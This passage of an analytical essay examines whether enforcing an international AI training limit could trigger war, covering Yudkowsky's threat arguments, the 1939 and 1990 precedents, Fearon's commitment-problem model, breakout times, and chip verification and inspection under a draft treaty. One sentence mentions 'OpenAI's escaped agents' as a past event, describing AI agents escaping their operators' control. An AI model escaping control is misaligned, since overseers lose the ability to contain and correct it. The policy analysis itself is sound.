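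Yudkowsky makes his best argument for stating the threat openly in his 2023 clarification. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian computing cluster might kill everyone, and so would bomb it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russia thought they were bluffing, it would build the cluster and they would attack, starting a war that an honest warning might have prevented. He adds that the warning would be just as necessary if the danger from AI were imaginary, because the frightened governments would behave the same way.

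This partly answers titotal's comparison of the two treaties. A promise never to bomb a nuclear-armed country prevents war only if governments would keep it even when terrified. If they wouldn't, a country that relied on the promise could provoke an attack it didn't expect. But Yudkowsky assumes that governments have already decided what they would do. Many would be unsure until the crisis came, and a public threat could push them into an attack they would otherwise have decided against.

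The target also might not find the force predictable. A Russian reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* commented that Yudkowsky's distinction had felt unintuitive at first, because the Russian state writes laws so broadly that everyone breaks them, and officials then choose whom to punish. A government that rules this way might well expect foreign powers to enforce an AI ban just as selectively. MIRI's draft would give it some grounds for that fear, since the Director-General could tighten the training caps while a run was under way, and Article XII lets each party act on its own reading of the evidence.

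### When a clearer threat lowers the risk

The risk of war from a threat is the chance that a state defies the threat, times the chance of a strike if it does, times the chance that the strike becomes a war. In the earlier formula, *c* × *e*, the first chance is *c* and the product of the other two is *e*. All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the dispute.

| Threat | Defiance | Strike if defied | War if struck | Risk of war |
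|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Clear, and most states heed it | 2% | 90% | 20% | 0.36% |
| Clear, but defiance stays the same | 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Clear, and it provokes defiance | 15% | 90% | 20% | 2.7% |

The chance of a strike is higher with a clear threat because a government finds it harder to back down after committing itself in public. On these figures, a clear threat makes war less likely than a vague one only if it cuts defiance from 10% to below about 5.6%. Yudkowsky expects something like the second row, while his critics expect the third or fourth.

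The table probably makes the clear threat look safer than it is, because it assumes a 20% chance of escalation throughout. A state that goes ahead after an unmistakable warning is likely to be unusually determined or well armed, or to have prepared its retaliation. The clear threat could still be the safer one. With defiance at 2%, the chance of escalation would have to reach about 56% before the clear threat became as dangerous as the vague one.

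A sincere promise not to attack would eliminate the risk from this route, no matter how many states defied the limit. So if avoiding war were the only aim, such a promise would be better than any threat of force. A threat could be justified only by the harm that unchecked AI might do, including any wars it might cause, or by Yudkowsky's view that frightened governments would attack anyway.

### How Hitler took Britain's warnings in 1939

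Yudkowsky supports his case for plain threats with two historical examples in which he thinks a misunderstood threat led to war. The first is the German invasion of Poland. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a view that Hitler read Britain's warnings himself instead of having diplomats explain them, and mistook the polite wording for a willingness to give way.

British leaders worried about this kind of mistake in 1939, and they gave Poland a public guarantee on 31 March. According to *What's the context?* (2019), by British government historians, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain faced a major decision, and the guarantee would end the "agonising doubts and indecisions". On 22 August, Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that some people in Berlin seemed to think Britain would no longer fight for Poland now that Germany had reached an agreement with the Soviet Union. "No greater mistake could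 be made," he wrote, adding that Britain would, if necessary, use all its forces without delay. He mentioned the claim that a clearer British position would have prevented war in 1914, and said that this time there would be "no such tragic misunderstanding".

The letter appears in *Developments Leading Immediately to the Outbreak of Hostilities*, a collection of British diplomatic documents. When the ambassador, Sir Nevile Henderson, delivered it the next day, he warned Hitler repeatedly that attacking Poland would mean war. Hitler replied in writing that he had noted Britain's statement and that it could "make no change in the determination of the Reich Government". The British warnings seem to contain no soft language that he could have misread.

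One of Yudkowsky's commenters corrected him on the role of advisers, and pointed out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, whom he considered an expert on Britain. Ribbentrop was sure the British were bluffing, and had the German embassy in London send Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement.

Hitler did misjudge Britain, though. Overy's *The Summer Ends, The War Begins* reports that on 1 September, after the invasion had begun and Britain and France had demanded that German troops withdraw, Hitler's valet heard him say, "They'll chicken out again." The year before, at Munich, both countries had let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. The new demands also had no deadline, and Hitler couldn't tell whether they were ultimatums. So Yudkowsky is right that Hitler underestimated the danger of war, but the main problem was that Hitler didn't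 believe the warnings, which Chamberlain had already stated plainly.

Hitler might have invaded Poland even if he had believed the threat of war. History Hit's *How Did Britain Respond to Hitler's Tearing Up of the Munich Agreement?* leaves that question open. Hitler told Henderson, the British ambassador, that he was 50 and would rather have the war now than at 55 or 60. Evans, in *Hitler and the origins of the war, 1919-1939*, points to evidence that Hitler had far-reaching plans for an empire in eastern Europe. A threat of war is unlikely to deter someone who expects a war and prefers to have it soon.

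A coalition enforcing an AI limit could easily struggle, as Chamberlain did, to make its threats believable. No state has gone to war to stop a training run, so the coalition would have no precedent to support its first warning. If it then failed to act on a violation, its next warning would be even less believable.

### What Saddam Hussein expected in 1990

Yudkowsky's other example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which he says many people blame on a diplomatic misunderstanding by Saddam Hussein. This view was common at the time. According to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991), a senior State Department official, John Kelly, told a congressional committee two days before the invasion that the United States had no formal commitment to protect Kuwait. Representative Lee Hamilton said that such statements openly invited Saddam to attack. The previous week, the American ambassador, April Glaspie,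 had told Saddam that Washington took no position on his dispute with Kuwait, a statement critics later called a green light. The Washington Institute's *Saddam's Strategy* (1990) concluded that Saddam had "every reason to believe" the American reaction would be milder than it was.

Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 have weakened this account. *Conspiring Bastards* (Brands, 2012) uses them to argue that historians need to revise the green-light theory. Al-Marashi, reviewing the published version by Brands and David Palkki, agreed that Saddam distrusted Washington too much to have believed a friendly signal. Tariq Aziz, Saddam's deputy prime minister, had denied the story in 1991, saying in an interview that Iraq had expected an American attack on the morning of the invasion (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Envoy Never Gave Green Light to Hussein, Aziz Says*). His denial carries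 some weight because it undercut Baghdad's own attempt to shift the blame to Glaspie by releasing a transcript of the meeting.

Chardell's *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) gives the fullest alternative account. He argues that Saddam feared the United States and Israel would use the Soviet Union's retreat to break Iraq. Kuwait was pumping more oil than it had agreed to, which lowered the price and hurt Iraq's economy, and Saddam concluded that Kuwait was part of a plot against Iraq. He also expected another Israeli attack like the one in 1981 on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. On the night he decided to invade, Iraqi intelligence was reporting that Israel had already picked its targets.

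Even a clearly conditional threat can look like preparation for aggression. Saddam himself had threatened that April that Iraq would "make fire eat half of Israel" if Israel attacked. American and Israeli officials recognised privately that he feared a strike and was trying to deter it, but several later writers took the speech as cover for his plans against Kuwait or as a distraction from problems at home.

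Chardell's evidence shows what Saddam feared better than it shows how much that fear mattered compared with money. Iraq owed about $80 billion after its war with Iran, and the Kuwaiti emir had refused to cancel Iraq's debt to him. The records don't show that a clear American warning would have failed. Aziz also said that Glaspie hadn't warned Saddam against invading, because the two never discussed an invasion.

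On Chardell's account, Saddam already expected the United States and its allies to attack or strangle his regime, and he wasn't counting on an easy success that a plainer warning would have ruled out. A threat can't restrain someone who thinks the punishment is coming anyway. Schelling argued that a threat needs a matching assurance, because the target has to believe that obeying will keep it safe. A coalition would therefore have to convince a suspicious government both that it would bomb an illegal data centre and that it would leave the country alone if there wasn't one.

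Yudkowsky defends the 1981 strike on Osirak as a model of enforcement, arguing that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But Wafiq al-Samarrai, an Iraqi military intelligence officer whom Chardell cites, wrote that the fear of another such strike was "a strong factor in moving the battle to Kuwait". The strike may therefore have helped cause the war, which Yudkowsky blames on a misunderstanding.

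### Whether any informed state would agree

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more basic answer to the title's question: "Not if they understand the threat." Like Scher, they argue that ASI would kill its builders too. They note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die.

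If this is right, states that believe in the danger would mostly comply without being threatened, so the threat of force matters for states that don't believe in it.

The claim that no state would defy the ban if it understood the danger is true almost by definition when "understand" means accepting that ASI would kill everyone. If it means knowing the arguments and the evidence, the claim looks false. Security scholars at Stanford's CISAC know the arguments, yet their paper *Today's AI Threat* calls the comparison between AI and nuclear war misleadingly simple and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Yudkowsky says that the founders of the leading AI companies have heard the case and can't be talked out of their optimism. He thinks their industry selects for people like that. National politics may do the same, and a president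 who hopes to win the AI race has similar reasons to be optimistic.

Informed people also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and everyone would support them if it were 50% or more. Two governments could read the same research and reach estimates at opposite ends of that range. OpenAI's escaped agents have probably moved some officials towards the higher figure, but nothing has happened on the scale of the disaster titotal imagined, in which millions die.

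A government convinced that ASI would kill everyone might still break the limit. MIRI's draft caps training far below the level at which anyone expects ASI, to leave a wide margin of safety, so such a government could see no harm in training a model somewhat over the cap. It would then regard a strike on its data centre as unprovoked.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders might see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and might take the gamble. They argue that a coalition such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain could still deter such a leader by making it completely clear that it would use force. This is plausible when the target is weak. A small country's leaders would not have to believe that AI is dangerous, only that the coalition believed it and would act on that belief. But leaders who did not believe it would be obeying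 a rule they thought was foolish because stronger countries had threatened to bomb them, and they might look for ways to cheat.

The answer is much less convincing when one of the great powers stays out. If China thought the danger was exaggerated, it would have reasons to defy the coalition's threat, and it could retaliate if the coalition carried it out. The plain warning that Yudkowsky recommends would then make a strike more likely without doing much to reduce defiance, as in the table's third row. If the coalition attacked a Chinese data centre, the chance of war would probably be higher than 20%.

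## How a limit could give a state reason to attack early

A war over an AI limit could also start without an ultimatum. A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even if no other state plans to attack it. This is the commitment problem mentioned earlier. A limit can reduce this danger or create it, depending on how it changes each side's expectations about its future strength.

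### Why rivals usually have a better option than war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

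If leaders are rational, something must keep them from finding such a split. Fearon finds two main reasons. States may hide their strength or resolve to get a better deal, and so misjudge each other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some settlement to war, but one would have reason to break it later and there is no world government to stop it. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these are commitment problems too.

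Inspectors can help reveal hidden information under an AI limit, but they can't solve a commitment problem by themselves. A commitment problem can cause a war even when two governments each know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Better information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler.

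Fearon points out that a weakening state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break that promise. Fear of Russia's future demands made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

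### When a weakening state fights

Fearon's model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period the two states share stakes worth 1, and if they fight, the winner takes all the stakes from then on. Let *p*₁ be the weakening state's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period onwards. Let *d* be the weight it puts on the next period, so if *d* = 0.9, next year's stakes count nine-tenths as much as this year's. All present and future stakes are together worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 when *d* = 0.9. Let *c* be the cost of war in units of one period's stakes (in the earlier formula, *c* was the chance of a crisis).

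Fighting now is worth *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer this period is the whole of the stakes, worth 1. From the next period the rival is stronger and will offer only just enough to prevent a war, so the weakening state can expect no more than fighting would be worth by then. It therefore attacks now if

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × (*p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

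Suppose *d* is 0.9, war lowers the state's payoff by 1, and the state has a 60% chance of winning today. If that chance is about to fall to 50%, fighting now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.6, so the state fights. If the chance will fall only to 55%, waiting is worth 5.05, so the state stays at peace.

| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Result |
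|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | War |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.9 | War |
| 50% | 6 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. If the state's chance drops from 60% to 55% and then to 50% a period later, the rival can avoid war by making concessions. It would concede 95% of the stakes in the first period, 90% in the second and 40% in every period after that. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different kinds of war, including preventive and preemptive ones.

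The damage from war must also be small enough. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, rearrange the condition to show the most damage a state would accept and still attack. With the numbers above, a fall in the chance of victory to 50% causes war only if the damage is less than five periods' stakes, and a fall to 55% only if it is less than half of one period's stakes. The table's last row sets the damage at 6, a level a nuclear war might reach. Fighting is then worth nothing even with a 60% chance of victory, and fighting later would be worth less than nothing, so the state would give in later rather than fight.

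This is reassuring about war between the United States and China, but less so than it looks. The formula measures the cost of war relative to the stakes. A government that thought artificial superintelligence (ASI) would decide who runs the world would see much larger stakes, so the same number of deaths would count as a smaller cost. The model also assumes that the worst result of peace is getting nothing, so a government that expected its rival to destroy it might fight even at a cost of 6.

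It is not known how much power AI could shift between nuclear states. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. If nuclear deterrence survived, a country that lost the AI race could still protect itself, so it would have much less reason to attack early.

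War also occurs fairly easily in Fearon's version because the rising state sets the terms. In Powell's version, the weakening state makes the offers, so it can keep more of the stakes after it declines. If war also reduced its rival's payoff by 1, the weakening state would fight only if its chance of winning were about to fall from 60% to below roughly 34%.

### How a limit can remove the fear or create it

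On this theory, if the United States and China each fear that the other will pull far ahead, a cap that holds both at a similar level removes the shift in power that would make either want to attack. A limit that only slowed AI down could also help, for the same reason that the two-step decline caused no war.

Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, since this can keep others from attacking it. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI cap would be a similar bargain: the leader would give up a chance of dominance in return for greater safety. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft agreement. If China fears that lead, giving it up would also be one of the main ways the agreement contributes to peace.

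A cap might also leave less to fight over. Liu and Wen show that a rising power can sometimes avoid a trade war by keeping trade barriers that make the disputed market less valuable. Both countries are poorer than they could be, but the weakening one has less to gain from a trade war. A limit that kept everyone from building ASI would similarly sacrifice its benefits.

But a badly designed limit could create the shift in power it was meant to prevent. A cap on training, for example, could still let the leader use the models and chips it already has. If these improved the leader's weapons and economy year after year, the weaker state would keep losing ground, having given up its means of catching up. It would then have more reason to attack now than later, which it wouldn't if the leader's advantage stayed constant. A country outside the agreement could be even worse off if members refused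 to sell it chips while using their own.

Complying with a demand can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A government asked to dismantle its data centres could reason the same way, since losing them would make the next demand harder to refuse.

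Introducing a limit in small steps would give states less reason to attack early. Powell explains that states can trade sources of military power peacefully when each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and that the danger comes from a large, sudden change. Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, though mainly because governments aren't yet willing to accept all of it.

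Scher and colleagues' draft would also gather chips into declared sites, where they would be easier to monitor and to bomb. If armies came to depend on those sites, each side might gain by striking first. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first has a three-in-four chance of winning. Attacking would be worth $55 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself, because Europe's leaders had lived at peace before July 1914 with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage is more likely to leave less room for a deal when something else has gone wrong.

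A limit that is about to end can also give a state reason to act early. If a ten-year ban were due to expire in January and everyone expected the United States to win the race that followed, China would have reason to act before then. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed deadline by tying the end of their agreement to conditions instead of a date. They suggest a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. A shared project could help a lot, because no country would expect to lose when the ban ended. But governments could disagree about whether the conditions had been met, and one that expected the others to lift the ban anyway would again have reason to act before it ended.

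### Breakout time

Even a limit that treats both sides equally leaves each able to break it. The danger then depends on each side's breakout time. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

If both countries would need two years to break out of the limit, each would have some chance to notice the other's attempt and respond without force. If one needs three months and the other a year, the slower country could suddenly lose power and be unable to catch up in time. Fear of this alone could lead it to attack. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would fall to 20% if its rival broke out. With the cost of war set at 1, the state in the model attacks once it believes the chance of a breakout in the next period is above about 14%, even if the rival has no such plan.

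Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a country already has. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong that treats breakout time as the basis of an enforceable pause, notes that a country with more chips can train larger models and advance faster from one level of capability to the next. The post also stresses control of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that make advanced chips. The sale of a $400 million machine is easier to trace than the sale of a $40,000 chip, and a country that tried to build its own machines would first have to master the optics and the lasers. Controlling the machines would therefore slow a country that had no chips, but not one that already had a million.

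Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement might let a country that decided to ignore it build ASI before anyone could stop it, because existing chips could stay in monitored data centres so that people can keep using today's AI. If states instead decommissioned their chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough, at least against rogue states. But if a country could build ASI soon after breaking the agreement, sanctions would have little time to work.

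If countries decommissioned their chips, the country with the most would give up the most, while the one with the best access to chip factories could rebuild first. Equal breakout times may therefore matter as much as long ones for preventing war.

Breakout times would also shrink if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training ASI would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. On the draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100 chips would need about four months to train it. A year later the same chips would need about 39 days, and a year after that about 13. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous.

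Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. If only one country knew about it, only that country's breakout time would fall. The draft's restrictions on research would have to work very well to keep breakout times stable for decades.

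A limit could also lead to war if it became harder to police. Powell shows that a state may attack because deterring a rival forever would cost more than eliminating the threat once. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the United States would then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war. But if ever smaller data centres became dangerous, monitoring would cost more every year, and some government might wonder whether to attack rather than keep paying for it.

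### Whether a stronger state could promise restraint

The stronger state could try to reassure its rival that it won't abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. The paper treats a ban on superintelligence as a separate option from the one it studies, in which the United States builds such AI. But a country would face the same problem under a limit if it could break out faster than the others or would take the lead when the limit ended.

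They see two main obstacles. First, AI could change how much a penalty hurts, since a sum that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Second, intentions change. A new president might be more aggressive, or the same president might become more aggressive if domination suddenly became possible.

In the model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above 10% is enough. Even the prospect of nuclear war may therefore not always prevent an attack, because a government that expects to lose its country by waiting may accept a terrible war instead.

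Patell and Guest examine several kinds of commitment:

| Commitment | Why it might reassure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises to respect other countries' sovereignty | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | Voters may not mind, and a dominant country may no longer need foreign goodwill |
| Costs that the country pays whatever it does later | Paying might show good intentions | An aggressive country has even more reason to pay, so the payment reveals nothing |
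| Money or chips in a third party's hands | The country loses them if it attacks | They may be worth too little by then, or the country may take them back by force |
| AI that lacks dangerous abilities or refuses to use them | Domination would be much harder | Developers can't make AI refuse reliably, and a rival can't be sure that no other system exists |
| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | They would be useless for a first strike | Someone could fool the sensors, and other weapons might have no such lock |
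| Automatic penalties for striking first, such as cutting power to military data centres | The attacker would cripple itself | A false alarm could trigger them, and the country could build new systems without them |

Placing chips abroad seems the most useful of these for an AI limit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and still use them remotely. If the United States broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy them. This would also lengthen America's breakout time, so a rival wouldn't have to rely only on the penalty. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. If it did, it would have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause.

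The United States could take more modest steps, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over a first strike, or writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. None of these would convince a suspicious rival on its own, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might lead a rival to think such weapons were coming.

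Patell and Guest are more hopeful about combining these measures when a rival is unsure whether AI could let anyone dominate, or whether the United States would want to, because such a rival needs less convincing. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the United States has to show restraint only until then. This is sensible, but the rival's doubts about whether domination is possible would probably fade as a breakthrough approached, making reassurance more urgent and harder to give.

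Another approach is to make losing the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that countries are driven into an all-out race by the expectation that the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict through greater resilience. In Fearon's model, a country that could withstand a rival's lead would have a better chance of winning a later war, and so less reason to fight now.

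### What the model leaves out

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to ASI and concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of war before any state builds it. This is plausible, but Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that the preventive motives created by a coming shift in power are rarely enough by themselves to start a war.

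The chances of winning in the model are also leaders' guesses. Nobody knows whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage, and Patell and Guest point out that a rival might attack because it believed AI could, even if it was wrong. A government that doubted AI could give such an advantage might do very little if its rival broke the limit.

It matters even more whether leaders think anyone could control ASI. If they all believed that nobody could, most of the commitment problem would disappear. A promise not to build ASI would be easy to trust, because no state would expect to gain by breaking it. The problem would be worst if one government expected to control ASI and another was sure it would fail. The first would want to build it and would have nothing to offer the second in return, because the second wouldn't expect to survive to enjoy a share of the benefits.

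The model also treats each state as a single person, but the people who choose a war may not be the ones who suffer from it. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. A president who had promised to win the AI race might judge a treaty partly by how it would affect the next election. Domestic politics can also prevent wars, since voters and legislators may refuse to fight over a danger they don't believe in.

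The model doesn't include private companies, which build most frontier AI. A company might break a limit without its government's knowledge, and a rival state might not believe that the government didn't know. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

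## Hidden projects, false alarms and inspection

A government might attack over a violation that never happened. In the earlier example, a state went to war once it thought its rival was more than about 14% likely to break out, even if the rival had no such plan. A government's beliefs about a rival depend on what its intelligence agencies and inspectors can observe. They can miss a real violation, or report one at a site where none occurred.

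### What other states can observe

Large AI projects are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that go into AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up, and finds that compute is the easiest to account for. Staff are harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An intelligence agency might still notice if many of them disappeared into a government project.

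Better algorithms leave almost no physical trace, so outsiders may learn of them only when a model proves more capable than they would expect from its training compute.

The purpose of a computation is also hard to judge from outside. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only on cooperative cloud services. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

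Small clusters of chips are probably the biggest gap in detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as violations come to need less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

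New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. If states tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those that already existed when the agreement began, though there would still be many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

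For now, the sites that are hardest to find are also the least dangerous. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could break the 10^24 FLOP cap within days. But if training ASI took 10^27 FLOP, as in the earlier illustration, the same site would need more than six years, so a coalition would have time to investigate slowly. If the compute needed kept falling by two-thirds a year, after two years the site would need less than nine months, and satellites might still miss it.

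### The observability problem

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), describes how gaps like these could lead to an attack. Suppose China stockpiles high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead in AI. The United States might sabotage the harmless project, and China might retaliate. If the United States instead missed a real surge, China could reach superintelligence first. A frightened government might therefore decide that attacking is less dangerous than waiting for better evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

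The essay gives four reasons to expect mistakes. First, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials learned this in January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them. Second, progress may come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread across many labs and sites. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology.

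A treaty would make some of this easier. Under MAIM, a government has to judge how close its rival is to ASI, and chips are only a clue. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to find out whether anyone had an undeclared cluster or had trained a model above the cap. Those facts are easier to establish because the rules apply directly to chips and training. Gathering chips into declared sites would also leave fewer places to watch. However, speed would still be a danger if breakout times were short, and governments could still confuse monitoring with theft.

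However, a treaty would also create false alarms. An unmonitored university cluster of 20 H100s, which nobody would care about under MAIM, would violate the draft treaty, and someone would have to work out whether it was an oversight or part of something larger.

### How false alarms can outnumber violations

If real violations were rare, even fairly accurate intelligence would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agencies are watching 1,000 suspect sites, of which 20 (2%) violate the limits. If the agencies flag 90% of the violating sites and 10% of the compliant ones, they will flag 18 violating sites and 98 compliant ones. Only about 15.5% of the flagged sites would be real violations.

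A second check that is just as accurate helps a lot, provided that it makes its mistakes independently of the first:

| Checks that flag the site | Violations flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Two, independent | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Two, often misled by the same thing | 16.2 | 49 | 25% |
| Three, independent | 14.6 | 1 | 94% |

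In the third row, an innocent site that looked suspicious the first time has an even chance of looking suspicious again. This could easily happen if one check used satellite images and the other electricity records, since a data centre doing heavy scientific work might look suspicious in both. Requiring more checks also means that the agencies would miss more violations, about a quarter of them with three checks.

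Governments could also disagree about the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. One that initially believed 20% of suspect sites were violations would be 69% sure that a site was a violation after a single flag.

Even 15.5% might be enough to prompt an attack. The state in the earlier example went to war at 14%, so if it treated every violation as an attempt to break out, it would attack after a single flag. Both figures rest on invented numbers, but a government that fears conquest or extinction is unlikely to wait for the proof a court would require. If it attacked on evidence this weak, most of its targets would be innocent.

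Real error rates could be much higher or lower than these. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to respond to ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification and a closer look at the suspicious site. In an extreme case, the accuser could ask the other state to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be expensive, but it would relieve much of the pressure to act quickly, because a training run on those clusters couldn't finish in the meantime. It wouldn't help with a hidden site, since the accused state would deny having one.

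### What Article X would do in a crisis

A challenge inspection could provide a good second check, since inspectors inside a building can learn things that satellites can't. Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party with credible information can request one, but the Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, others may watch the site, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

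The 24-hour deadline would probably calm a crisis. Removing thousands of chips from a data centre in a day would be difficult and conspicuous, though the owner could wipe records or send a trained model elsewhere. The searches outside the site are riskier. If the site were a Chinese military base, American officials might stop soldiers' cars at the gate.

Inspections require consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of itself. This provision is the most likely to make a crisis worse, because the accuser will probably take a refusal as a sign of guilt. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would not suit a council of two, but the United States and China could each agree to accept a few inspections a year that they couldn't veto.

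The limit of 20 inspections a year protects countries from harassment and from spying disguised as inspection. But it could leave many suspicions unresolved. If all 116 flagged sites in the example were in one country, inspecting them would take nearly six years.

Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project early or explain that a suspicious site is harmless. The draft forbids retaliation against them and their families, and tells parties to offer them asylum and arrange safe travel. These protections could themselves start a crisis. China might well treat an engineer who took secrets to the American embassy as a spy, and under the draft, imprisoning the engineer would be a further violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Asylum and money would also give people a reason to invent violations.

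The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, using their own intelligence agencies. Neither seems likely to join on other terms, and each might catch the other's mistakes. But if they reached different conclusions, no neutral body would have the authority to settle the matter.

Article X also forbids parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, or to hide activities from that monitoring. This should help keep the peace, since both sides get steady evidence without needing anyone's permission during a crisis.

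### Checking what chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in the results. The methods that depend on people could begin with relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

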